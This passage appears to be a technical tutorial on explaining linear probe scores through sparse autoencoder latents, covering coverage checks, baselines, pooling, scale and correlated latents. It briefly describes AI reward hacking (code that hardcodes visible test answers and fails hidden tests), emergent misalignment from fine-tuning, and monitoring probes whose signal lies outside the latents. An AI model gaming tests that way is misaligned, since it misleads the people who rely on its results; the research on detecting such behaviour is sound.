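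Some evidence favours latent probes. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used activations from GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 latents. They took each latent's highest activation over all tokens and fitted a probe on the 1,000 latents that differed most between classes. This probe outperformed one on the last token's activation at detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions, but did worse on sentiment with few training examples. It also generalised worse in two of four tests on a different kind of text.

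Part of that advantage probably comes from reading every token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that latent probes beat the activation methods on 2.2% of tasks when both read only the last token. The figure rose to 19.6% when the latent probes read all tokens, then dropped to 8.7% when an activation probe could also read them all. Taking maxima also complicates the attribution, because different latents can reach their maxima at different tokens. The sum Σ v_i Δz_i still holds if z_i is the maximum, but the list no longer describes any single activation.

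A more recent approach changes the SAE. Malandri, Mercorio and Serino (2026), in *ProbeSAE*, continue training an existing SAE on 100,000 labelled texts while fitting a probe to its latents. The loss has three parts:

L = reconstruction error + λ · (number of active latents) + β · (classification error of the probe)

The third part rewards the SAE for latents that help the probe. The published AUCs below were measured on test texts from the same data sets as the training texts.

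| Task, model and layer | Latents before tuning | Latents after tuning | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.813 | 0.867 | 0.806 |
| Toxicity, Gemma-2-2B, layer 16 | 0.809 | 0.847 | 0.803 |
| Toxicity, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 17 | 0.830 | 0.916 | 0.913 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 0.790 | 0.827 | 0.823 |
| Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 17 | 0.712 | 0.879 | 0.888 |

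After tuning, the latent probe was better in four cases out of five and 0.009 behind in the fifth. So a probe on latents doesn't have to be less accurate on familiar text, but these figures don't cover unfamiliar text, where latent probes had done worst in the Google DeepMind test. Some of the gain may come from extra training on similar text rather than from the labels. Malandri and colleagues released matching SAEs trained with β = 0, which can be used to separate the two effects. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (2025) proposes a related method, which ties latents to labelled concepts during the SAE's training.

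### The coverage check

For an existing probe, what matters is how much of its score gap passes through the latents. To find out, compute the gap three times with the same w:

- on the activations, w·Δh
- on the SAE's reconstructions, which gives the sum of the latents' contributions, Σ (w·d_i) Δz_i
- on the errors, w·Δerror

The gap equals the latents' contribution plus the error term. Coverage is the latents' contribution divided by the gap. In the toxicity example, which uses invented numbers, the latents contributed 2.21 of a gap of 2.50, so the coverage was 88%. Coverage can exceed 100% when the error term has the opposite sign to the gap.

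Average coverage can look good even when coverage of individual texts is poor. If the error adds 1 to the score of one toxic comment and subtracts 1 from the score of another, it cancels out in the group mean, but an attribution for either comment would be off by 1. Anyone explaining single texts should compute coverage for each one. It also helps to count how often the probe's yes-or-no decision changes when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

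Tiwari and colleagues ran this kind of check on another group's published probe for reward hacking, which means earning a good mark without doing the task properly. The probe reads the last token at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B and separates correct solutions to small programming problems from those that hardcode the answers to the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. The SAE came from the same model and layer.

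The probe's margin, w·h, was 3.84 on the raw activation. The reconstruction accounted for 1.00 of this (26%) and the reconstruction error for the other 2.84 (74%). Tiwari and colleagues then used the trained multipliers described earlier to find the 50 latents that best reproduced the probe's score. Removing these latents flipped 32.7% of the probe's decisions on the reconstruction and 2.1% on the raw activation. Removing 100 latents flipped 4.5% of decisions on the raw activation, but removing still more lowered the rate to around 2%. Removing latents chosen by w·d_i also flipped about a third of decisions on the reconstruction and almost none on the raw activation.

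The results differ because removing a latent subtracts the same amount from both scores, and the original score is much larger. Even if the latents supplied all of the 1.00, removing them all would leave 2.84 of the original 3.84. Someone who tested only the reconstruction would conclude that the probe depends mostly on these 50 latents, when the published probe hardly depends on them.

Coverage of the score gap between cheating and honest code could be higher or lower than 26%. Tiwari and colleagues define the margin as w·h itself, not the difference in w·h between the two kinds of code. The constant w·b_dec therefore counts towards the reconstruction's 1.00 but would cancel in a gap.

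### Why a good reconstruction can miss the probe's direction

The usual measures of an SAE's quality average over all directions in activation space, while a probe reads only one. Suppose the probe's direction accounts for a thousandth of the variation in the activations, and the SAE keeps 26% of the signal along it. The squared error in that direction is then 0.74², or 0.55, of a thousandth, which adds 0.055 percentage points to the total error. The SAE in the truth-probe experiment had a total error of 21%, so nobody would notice the addition. Training gives the SAE little reason to fix it either, because a latent for a more prominent direction reduces the total by more. (Tiwari and colleagues give no average figure for the Qwen SAE, so it may have reconstructed activations poorly in general.)

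Much of the error is systematic, so averaging over many texts may not shrink the error term in a comparison of two large groups, as it would if the error were random noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the activation, for SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. On held-out activations, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. This suggests that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions. A probe whose w lies mainly among those directions would have most of its score in the error consistently across texts.

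The predictable part of the error is Bh, where h is the activation and B is the fitted map. It contributes w·(Bh) = (Bᵀw)·h to the score, which is itself a linear probe on the activation. The error term can therefore separate toxic from harmless comments as consistently as any latent, but it has no label and no list of texts on which it fires.

Larger SAEs had less predictable errors, presumably because they had learned some of the missing directions. But in the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active latents was similar. Large and small SAEs also had their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens. A wider dictionary may improve coverage for a given probe, but it isn't guaranteed to.

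### What to do when coverage is poor

The easiest remedy is to try another SAE for the same layer, because the probe stays the same. An SAE with more active latents per token is more likely to help than one that is only wider. Kantamneni and colleagues found that width made little difference to latent probes and that more active latents helped. Tyagi and Heimersheim likewise got worse results from an SAE with 262,000 latents and about 259 active per token than from one with 16,384 latents and about 408 active. These results concern the accuracy of new probes, so they are only indirect evidence about coverage. The drawback of a denser SAE is a longer list of smaller contributions. For chat models, Smith and colleagues recommend taking an SAE trained on ordinary text and fine-tuning it briefly on chat data.

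Changing the layer means fitting a new probe, since w applies only to the layer it came from. People who haven't yet settled on a probe can reasonably fit one at several layers and choose a layer where both accuracy and coverage are good.

Tuning the SAE together with a probe does not guarantee high coverage. The loss that Malandri and colleagues use rewards the performance of a new probe on the latents but does not preserve the score of an existing one, so coverage needs to be checked again after tuning. Adding a penalty on w·error would reward preserving that score directly, but the SAE could satisfy the penalty by learning one latent that points along w. Coverage would then be close to 100%, but the attribution would show only that the probe reads its own direction.

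Refitting the probe on latents may give good accuracy even where coverage of the old probe is poor, because information missing from the reconstruction often correlates with information that is present, and the new probe can use that instead. The probe that Smith and colleagues fitted to reconstructions lost almost nothing on ordinary prompts, but this doesn't mean that the latents explain the original probe. Anyone who replaces a probe this way should report how often the old and new probes agree on the texts in question, and present the attribution as an explanation of the new probe.

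If none of this works, it is better to report the coverage and leave out the ranking. Tiwari and colleagues did much the same with the code probe, which they treated as a case where their method didn't apply. There is no accepted cut-off, but comparing the error term with individual contributions gives a rough guide. In the toxicity example, the error term was 0.29. Insults contributed 1.60 and the lack of thanks and praise 0.40, both more than the net effect of everything the SAE missed. Addressing the reader as "you" contributed only 0.15, so something with no latent could easily matter more.

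## Choosing what to compare

A contribution is a share of the difference between a comment's score and a reference score, so it helps explain why the comment got its score rather than the reference score. With a different reference, the same probe and SAE can give a quite different explanation for the same comment.

We can see how different the results are by adding a fifth latent to the toxicity probe with the invented numbers. This latent has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 4.0 on every comment, toxic or harmless. A new comment contains an insult and several uses of "you", but no slur and no thanks. The table gives each latent's contribution to the comment's score against four references, ignoring the error term. The average comment is calculated over a collection in which one comment in five is toxic.

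| Latent | Activation | Against zero | Against the average comment | Against harmless comments | Against toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1.0 | +2.00 | +1.48 | +1.80 | +0.20 |
| Addressing the reader as "you" | 4.3 | +0.43 | +0.10 | +0.13 | −0.02 |
| Thanks and praise | 0 | 0 | +0.52 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| One rare slur | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| Always on | 4.0 | +2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
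| Sum over latents | | 4.43 | 2.00 | 2.44 | 0.23 |

The latent that is always on contributes 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.0 when compared with zero, as much as the insult. Its contribution is 0.5 × (4.0 − 4.0) = 0 when compared with either class, which is sensible because it can't help tell the classes apart. Comparing with zero also leaves out the lack of thanks and praise, which raises the score by 0.60 compared with harmless comments. People often use the zero reference without deliberately choosing it, because splitting a raw score into terms v_i z_i and ranking them is the same as comparing with zero.

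The average text is a better reference when the question is why a single input scored higher than texts usually do. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) uses the average activation over a large set of prompts as its baseline. The answer depends on which texts are averaged. If half the comments in the collection were toxic instead of a fifth, the insult's contribution would fall from 1.48 to 1.00.

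### Groups that differ in more than the label

Comparing the average positive text with the average negative text shows what separates the classes in the probe's score. But two groups of texts rarely differ only in the label. In the examples from Kantamneni and colleagues and from Sahoo and colleagues, the classes also differed in their final punctuation or in the benchmark they came from.

Suppose 80% of the toxic comments are about politics but only 20% of the harmless ones are. A latent for politics fires only on political comments, at 2.0, and has a weight of 0.3. Its average activation is 1.6 on toxic comments and 0.4 on harmless ones, so it contributes 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 to the gap in average probe score. If we instead compare toxic and harmless comments within each topic and average the results, its contribution drops to zero.

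Both numbers are correct. The probe does give political comments a higher score, and anyone worried that a monitor penalises political talk needs the 0.36. The comparison within topics shows what raises the score when the topic is the same, but it doesn't show that the probe also responds to the topic, so both comparisons are worth running.

Differences in format are often easier to remove beforehand. Tillman and Mossing's moderation data mixed plain passages with chat conversations. For their ordinary probes, they put each plain passage inside a user message so that every input was in chat format.

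### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two texts that differ in one respect, such as a comment and a polite rewrite of it. Pairs are useful because the texts are written or selected to have the same topic, length and format on both sides. They also make it possible to measure how consistent a change is across pairs, which can't be determined from the two groups' averages alone. For the same texts, pairing doesn't affect the average difference in contributions, because the mean of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the two groups' means.

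Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of replies from a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. Each pair had one misaligned and one acceptable reply to the same prompt. For each reply, they multiplied how far the activation along a latent's direction was above its average by how strongly that direction affected the reply's probability. They then subtracted one reply's result from the other's, expecting this to reduce the influence of whatever the two replies shared. With a linear probe, the second factor is the probe's fixed weight, so only the activations can differ within a pair.

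The top 100 latents from this ranking included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 ranked by change in activation alone. This fits the argument for multiplying the change by a weight. But the activation-only ranking compared the misaligned model with a separate aligned model, whereas this ranking compared replies from one model. The improvement could therefore come from the multiplication, the matched pairs or both.

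Pairs can also differ in more ways than intended. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features*, compared 2,000 search queries with versions that had generated text appended. They kept only pairs in which the longer version gave better search results. The latents that changed most separated the two versions clearly, but some of them may detect only the extra length or the generated prose, which every expanded query has. Pairs in which the added text made the results worse would be a useful control, since subtracting their average change would leave what is particular to helpful expansions.

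### False alarms against correct rejections

To find out why a probe flags harmless texts, one can compare its false alarms with the harmless texts it doesn't flag. Both groups have the same true label, so differences in the latents' contributions show which latents push a harmless text over the threshold. For a prompt like "How to kill a Python process", a latent for violence would be a likely cause. Comparing false alarms with correctly flagged texts could miss this latent, because it may be equally active in both groups.

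The probe's own score sorts the texts into these groups, so there will be a gap even if the errors have no common cause. If each latent's part of the score rises in a straight line with the total, its share of the gap is

Cov(v_i z_i, s) / Var(s)

computed over the harmless texts. In that case the comparison explains why the scores of harmless texts vary at all, and false alarms are simply the upper end of that variation.

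### The same text in two models

Fine-tuning can change a probe's score on the same text. To explain the change, researchers run identical tokens through the model before and after fine-tuning, using the same probe. Each Δz_i is then latent i's activation after fine-tuning minus its activation before. If each model writes its own reply instead, the activation changes mix the effects of the new model and the new text.

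The result of comparing two models also depends on which texts they are run on. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice or insecure code. They had no probe, so they ranked latents by the increase in average activation over 44 evaluation prompts. A latent for a "toxic persona" came tenth. When they measured the increase on samples of the fine-tuning data instead, it came 58th, and two of the ten latents that most strongly steered misalignment fell out of the top 1,000.

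Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct advice. Such a model is a better reference than the original for isolating the effect of the bad advice, because it was also fine-tuned on the same subject. Decreases in latent activation also matter. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the latents whose activation fell most and finds several for helpful-assistant personas that promote aligned behaviour.

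Both models should be compared using the same SAE, because latent 500 in one SAE has no connection with latent 500 in another. That SAE also has to reconstruct both models well. If fine-tuning adds something the SAE can't express, its effect on the score goes into the error term, and the latents show only the rest of the change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) argues that with a fixed SAE, any change in the latents reflects a genuine change in the model. Fixing the SAE does rule it out as the cause of the change, but the model may also have changed in ways the latents don't capture.

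SAEs trained on a base model often work tolerably on its chat version. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) tested this on six models. The share of variance that the SAE left unexplained rose by about 5% when the input switched from ordinary text to chat text, and by another 2–3% when the model also switched to the chat version. On identical tokens where the two models' activations differed substantially, only 10–50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing latents fire.

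An SAE can score well on a measure averaged over all directions and still reconstruct the probe's direction poorly. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares Gemma SAEs before and after further training on chat data. Both versions disrupted the model's predictions about equally, but the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction was 0.86 before the training and 0.98 after. Reconstruction of the probe's direction therefore needs to be checked separately in each model.

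Accurate reconstruction matters less in some other uses of a shared SAE. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) uses an SAE trained only on an original image model to encode both that model and an edited one, then writes latent values from the original into the edited model. In one test, the result didn't change when the SAE's explained variance fell from 0.78 to 0.47. But this method leaves the reconstruction error in place and adds only the chosen direction, whereas an attribution has to explain the entire gap.

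A crosscoder is an alternative to using one model's SAE for both. It learns a shared dictionary in which each latent has a direction in either model, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe. In the usual design the two directions share one activation, so the difference lies in the directions, and latent i contributes

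z_i · w·(d_i(after) − d_i(before))

The decoders' constants also differ between the models, so they no longer cancel. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to find the small shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes, so they may miss the changes that someone auditing a slightly altered model is looking for.

### Which tokens count

For a probe on the last token, Δz_i is the difference at that token. Other probes pool over the text, so the comparison depends on the text's length.

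With mean pooling, latent i's part of the score is v_i times its average activation over the T tokens. Token t contributes exactly v_i z_i,t / T of this. The encoder has to run on each token before averaging, as with groups of texts. Suppose the insult latent, which has weight 2.0, fires at 6.0 on one token. It adds 1.2 to the score of a 10-token comment, but only 0.2 to that of a 60-token comment. Text that every input shares, like a system message, dilutes the average further, and Wang and colleagues left it out.

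With max pooling, which uses each latent's highest activation in the text, the contributions still add up, but assigning them to individual words is risky. Suppose the insult latent has a probe weight of 2.0 and reaches 5.0 on "idiot" and 4.5 on "moron". Its whole contribution of 10.0 appears to come from "idiot", but deleting that word lowers the score by only 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0, because the latent's maximum is then 4.5.

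A latent's maximum activation also tends to be higher in longer texts, because it has more tokens on which to fire. A latent that fires on each token independently with 1% probability has an 18% chance of firing at least once in 20 tokens and an 87% chance in 200. If toxic texts are longer than harmless ones, many latents unrelated to toxicity will appear more active in them. Cutting texts to the same length removes this effect but may cut off the toxic part.

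Max pooling suits activations less well. Taking the highest value of each coordinate of h across tokens produces a vector that no single token had, so the SAE's equation doesn't apply to it. Tillman and Mossing found that max pooling made activation probes worse but latent probes better. They had expected this, because taking each coordinate's maximum separately makes sense only if the individual coordinates mean something.

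Tyagi and Heimersheim also test attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. These weights vary from text to text, so some of the score gap comes from differences in the weights rather than in the pooled latents.

### Scale

Rescaling a latent leaves its contribution unchanged, but it can reorder a ranking by weight alone or by change alone. In the toxicity example, dividing the activations of the latent for "you" by ten and multiplying its weight by ten would move it from first place to third in a ranking by change. Its weight would rise from the smallest of the four to equal that of the latent for thanks and praise.

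Ranking latents by weight alone, as Tiwari and colleagues did with w·d_i, gives results that depend on the lengths of the decoder directions. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* scales every direction to length one. This sets a common convention for length, but it doesn't account for how much each latent changes.

Cohen's d removes the units from the change by dividing it by a standard deviation:

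d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation within the groups

The normalised difference measures how cleanly a latent separates the groups, whatever the latent's scale, so it is a fair way to compare changes across latents or to select latents for a new probe. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim, Kantamneni and colleagues got better probes from normalised differences when they selected fewer than 32 latents, while raw differences were good enough for larger selections.

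But d does not include the probe's weights. Multiplying d by the latent's weight and by the standard deviation used to compute d gives the contribution again. For matched pairs, Dong and colleagues divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. This can give a high value to a latent that changes consistently but adds little to the score. For example, a latent that rises by 0.01 on average with a standard deviation of 0.001 gets a value of 10, but with a weight of 2.0 it adds only 0.02 to the score on average.

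### Averages and single texts

An average contribution near zero can hide large effects on individual texts. Suppose a latent for quoting other people has a weight of 1.0 and an activation of 2.0 on harmless comments. Its activation is 4.0 on the half of toxic comments that quote someone and 0 on the other half. Relative to harmless comments, the latent raises the score by 2.0 for the first half and lowers it by 2.0 for the second. These contributions average to zero, so the latent doesn't appear in a ranking for the two classes, although it may be the largest contribution to the score of any one comment.

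An average can also come from a handful of texts. The rare slur contributed only 0.06 to the gap between the classes. If it appears in one toxic comment in 50, with an activation of 2.5, it adds about 7.4 to the score of that comment compared with the harmless average. (With so few examples, the average itself is uncertain.)

It therefore helps to report the standard deviation of each latent's contribution across texts, and the shares of texts in which the contribution is positive and negative. Also ranking latents by their average absolute contribution would bring the quoting latent to the top, and plotting its contribution to individual texts would show that it raises the score in some and lowers it in others.

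Sometimes the average describes individual texts well. Wang and colleagues found that for the latents that best steered misalignment, the activation on any single evaluation prompt could distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones fairly accurately. The 44-prompt average for these latents therefore didn't depend on a few extreme prompts, which the average alone couldn't have shown.

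## Latents that are active together

Comments that contain insults also tend to contain exclamation marks, informal spelling and the word "you", so the latents for all of these are often active on the same texts. When latents' activations rise and fall together, many ways of dividing a probe's weight among them produce nearly the same scores. Each latent's contribution depends on how the weight is divided, but the group's total contribution stays nearly the same.

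### Two latents, one signal

Suppose latents A and B always have the same activation, and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on the pair. The weights could be 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3, and each text's score would be the same in all three cases. The table shows each latent's contribution when both rise by one unit, along with two common penalties on a probe's weights, L2 (the sum of the squared weights) and L1 (the sum of their absolute values).

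| Weights on A and B | Contributions | Sum | L2 penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | +1 and +1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 0 | +2 and 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 and −3 | +5 and −3 | 2 | 34 | 8 |

The three probes always give the same score, so no data set can show which weights are right. Yet someone reading the contributions would conclude that B raises the score if the weights are 1 and 1, has no effect if they are 2 and 0, and lowers the score if they are 5 and −3.

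An L2 penalty favours weights of 1 on A and 1 on B. An L1 penalty rules out 5 and −3 but is the same for every split without a negative weight, so the choice among those splits depends on details of the fitting algorithm. Exact ties are rare in practice. If A's activation is always 10% larger than B's, L1 puts all the weight on A, because a weight of 1.82 on A contributes as much as a weight of 2 on B. L2 still splits the pair almost evenly, with contributions of about 1.10 from A and 0.90 from B. An unrelated latent that contributes 1.5 would therefore rank second under L1 and first under L2.

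Real latents are seldom identical, but small differences between them don't pin the weights down very well. With weights of 5 and −3, the pair adds this to the score:

5z_A − 3z_B = z_A + z_B + 4(z_A − z_B)

If the two activations never differ by more than 0.05 in the training data, the last term never exceeds 0.2. A weakly penalised fit may still include that term if it gets one or two more training labels right. But on an unusual text where A fires at 1.0 without B, A would add 1, 2 and 5 to the three probes' scores.

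The arithmetic is still correct for any given probe. If a company's probe has weights of 5 and −3, the contributions in the table correctly break down its score. But they don't show that detecting toxicity requires subtracting B, since another probe does equally well without doing so. For a probe on activations, w fully determines the latent weights w·d_i. But the coordinates of h are correlated too, so a different w could have fit the data equally well.

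### Suppressors

The latent for informal writing in the first section is what statisticians call a suppressor. It helped the probe only because subtracting it removed noise from the insult latent. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned that suppressors in brain recordings can make a classifier's weights a misleading map of the brain activity behind a mental state.

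*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example with two inputs. One is a signal plus noise and the other is the noise alone, so weights of 1 and −1 recover the signal exactly. Suppose the signal is 1 for toxic comments and 0 for harmless ones, with equally many of each, and the noise is informality, which is 0 or 2 with equal probability in both classes. The insult latent's activation is the signal plus the noise, and the informality latent's activation is the noise. The table gives the contributions relative to the average comment, on which the insult latent is at 1.5 and the informality latent at 1.0.

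| Signal | Noise | Insult latent | Informality latent | Contribution of insult latent | Contribution of informality latent | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | +1.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

In a comparison of the class means, the insult latent contributes the whole gap of 1.0, and the informality latent contributes nothing because its mean is 1.0 in both classes. On single comments, however, the informality latent contributes −1.0 to the score of an informal toxic comment and +1.0 to the score of a formal one. The insult latent contributes −0.5 to the formal comment's score, so the lack of slang appears to make that comment toxic. Each contribution is correct as a term in the sum, but it means little without the other latent's contribution.

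Many attribution methods credit suppressors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that several gradient-based methods return the weights when the model is linear. In the example, these methods give the informality latent as much importance as the insult latent. Permutation importance shuffles one input's values across texts and measures how much worse the model does. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) finds that it can also credit a suppressor. Shuffling the informality latent in the example lowers the probe's accuracy from 100% to 75%.

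*Explainable AI needs formalization* treats this as a failing, because a suppressor has no statistical association with the label. That criticism is fair if the aim is to find which latents carry information about toxicity. But if the aim is to explain how the probe gets its score, the informality latent deserves some credit, because a linear probe on the insult latent alone would be right on only three comments out of four.

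### Weights and activation patterns

Haufe's remedy is to report a second number for each input, called its activation pattern. For latents it is

a_i = Cov(z_i, score) / Var(score)

or how much latent i typically rises when the score rises by one. (Some versions leave out the division, which changes only the scale.) In the example, the insult latent has a pattern of 1 and the informality latent a pattern of 0.

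The weight gives how much the score would change if this latent changed and all the others stayed the same, while the pattern shows whether the latent tends to be higher on texts with high scores, for whatever reason. Haufe and colleagues make a similar distinction between uses of brain recordings. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates, whereas someone building a device that lets patients communicate needs the most accurate decoder, even if its weights mean little by themselves.

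Patterns have the opposite weakness to weights. Suppose a latent for exclamation marks fires at 2.0 on every toxic comment and never on harmless ones, but has a probe weight of zero. Its pattern is 2, twice that of the insult latent, although it adds nothing to any score. Multiplying weight by pattern avoids both problems when explaining why scores vary across a collection of texts. The product is 1 for the insult latent and 0 for the other two. It equals the share Cov(v_i z_i, s) / Var(s) used to compare false alarms with correct rejections, and for a probe on latents these shares always sum to 1. But the product can't separate identical latents, which still get products with opposite signs when their weights are 5 and −3.

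Printing the pattern beside the weight in any list of latents is worthwhile, since it takes only one covariance per latent. A large weight with a pattern near zero, or of the opposite sign, suggests that the latent corrects for another one. A large pattern with a weight near zero means that the latent tends to be active when scores are high but contributes little to them. Patterns depend on the collection of texts, so they need to be recomputed when it changes.

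The difference of class means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, is a kind of pattern, computed with the label in place of the score. A probe on latents that uses this difference as its weights therefore gives identical latents equal weights and suppressors zero weight. However, it does not remove the noise. In the example, its weights would be 1 and 0, and it would misclassify a quarter of the comments. The same holds for the coordinates of h in a difference-of-means probe on activations, but an irrelevant latent can still get a weight if its decoder direction overlaps with w.

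### How sparse autoencoders produce these groups

Some latents are correlated because the things they represent occur together, as insults and exclamation marks do. SAEs also create groups of related latents for reasons that have little to do with the texts.

A concept that has one latent in a small dictionary may have many in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. If the insult latent, which contributed 1.60 to the toxicity gap, were split into eight latents for different kinds of insult, each might contribute 0.20. The lack of thanks and praise, at 0.40, would then rank first, even though insults would still account for most of the gap.

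Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* describes a latent for words that start with S that fails to fire on "short", because a separate latent for "short" includes the starts-with-S direction. This lets the SAE use one fewer active latent, so training for sparsity encourages it. Suppose a latent for the word "idiot" absorbs the general insult latent in the same way. On a comment that calls someone an idiot, the general latent would be at 0, below its average of 0.1 on harmless comments. With a weight of 2.0, it would contribute −0.20. A reader who missed the "idiot" latent further up the list could conclude that the comment is less insulting than usual.

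SAEs can also mix correlated concepts in a single latent when too few latents can be active at once. For example, if half of all political texts contain insults and the SAE can use only one latent on political texts, at a fixed strength, the decoder direction with the smallest squared error is the politics direction plus half of the insult direction. A probe that reads only the insult direction would give this "politics" latent a weight of 0.5. On a calm political comment, the latent would contribute +0.5 and the error term would cancel it with −0.5. Allowing too many active latents can also cause mixing, because several sets of directions may then reconstruct the activations equally well.

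Decoder directions overlap even for latents that never fire together. A probe on activations therefore gives similar weights to latents with similar decoder directions, whether or not their concepts are related.

Latents may also come in groups whose unwanted parts cancel. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* traces this to the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. In the middle layers of the ten models the paper covers, this direction accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance because a few coordinates have enormous values. Although one latent could represent this direction, TopK SAEs often use several dozen partly aligned latents, which the paper calls tiles.

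Suppose two latents have directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), where the first coordinate is the dominant direction. To represent an activation of (10, 0), both fire at 6.25, and their second coordinates cancel. If the activation changes to (20, 0), both rise to 12.5. For a probe that reads only the second coordinate, the latents' contributions change by +3.75 and −3.75, even though that coordinate is still 0. These could easily be the two largest changes in the list.

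Removing a tile from a real model has a similar effect. In four models, removing only the part of an important latent that lay outside the dominant direction damaged the model's predictions 88 to 100% as much as removing the whole latent. This fits the explanation that removal breaks a cancellation. A penalty on activation size discourages tiles, because two tiles need a total activation of 12.5 to represent what one aligned latent represents with 10.

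In an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents active, one latent can switch on only if another switches off. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, looked for such changes by adding up to five adjectives to a noun and recording which latents stayed active on the noun. They reasoned that "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow", because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. They concluded that latents do not add up in this simple way outside idealised settings. Adding an insult to a political comment might therefore change how much the politics latents contribute to the probe's score, even though the topic is the same.

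### How much rankings change

The strength of the penalty can determine which latents rank highest. In Tiwari and colleagues' logistic truth probe, raising the penalty replaced most of the top 30 latents but barely changed accuracy. They concluded that the latents a logistic probe relies on are well defined only for a given penalty.

The truth direction they used instead comes from regressing the activations on two labels, whether a statement is true and whether it is negated, and keeping the coefficients for truth. The regression predicts activations from labels, so the result is a pattern, much like a difference of class means. Its ranking of the latents is reproducible, but that doesn't show that a logistic probe with the same accuracy depends on the same latents.

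Coefficients can also change sign when predictors are added to the regression. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* fits regressions that predict the probability a model gives to the right answer. The predictor is the activation's dot product with one latent's decoder direction at the last token of the prompt. A wider regression adds the same latent's values at up to eight earlier tokens and up to four answer tokens, and for GPT-2 it adds eight summary components of the earlier activations. The coefficient at the last token changed sign for 108 of 361 combinations of latent and task (30%), though some of these changes are probably noise in coefficients close to zero. The result shows that a coefficient depends on what else is in the regression (economists call this omitted-variable bias). It doesn't measure how much one latent's coefficient depends on other latents,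 because most of the added predictors were the same latent at other positions.

The same work measures overlap between latents more directly with the variance inflation factor. This is how many times larger the variance of a coefficient's estimate is than it would be if the predictor were uncorrelated with all the others. Values above 10 are a common warning sign. The median was between 78 and 142 in the four models, and 96 to 99% of the selected latents exceeded 10. A factor of 78 means that the other predictors explain about 98.7% of a latent's variance. However, these figures come from dot products with decoder directions, which are correlated by construction when the directions overlap. The latents' own activations are zero on most texts and could be much less correlated.

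Retraining the SAE from a different random start changes its latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks latents by how much worse the model predicts text when each one is removed. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Two latents counted as counterparts if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The top latents were less reproducible than the random ones because many of them were tiles.

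This did not hold in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance and 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents recurred. Adding an activation penalty in GPT-2 raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Removing the dominant direction before training and restoring it afterwards raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. These latents were ranked by their effect on the model, so a probe's top latents may be more or less reproducible. If w has little to do with the tiles, they will hardly appear in its attribution.

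### Adding up groups

The most useful remedy is to report contributions for groups of related latents. For a group G and a probe on activations, the contribution is

Σ v_i Δz_i = w · (Σ Δz_i d_i), summed over the latents in G

The vector in brackets is the part of the change in h that the group accounts for. It stays the same however the SAE divides it among the group's members. In the examples above, the eight insult latents again add up to 1.60, the two tiles add up to zero, and the informality and insult latents add up to the signal. Results from retrained SAEs also give some support for grouping. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that single latents often fail to recur between runs but that the subspaces they span largely do.

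Forming the groups is the difficult part. Correlation between activations finds twins, suppressors and tiles, because they fire together. It misses absorption, where one latent is inactive exactly when the other fires, and it may miss split latents, since a comment with one kind of insult often contains no other. Similarity between decoder directions is better at finding absorption and split latents, because the latents involved share a direction. But it misses suppressors whose directions are unrelated to those of the latents they correct. Using both measures and then reading the labels should find more related latents than either measure alone.

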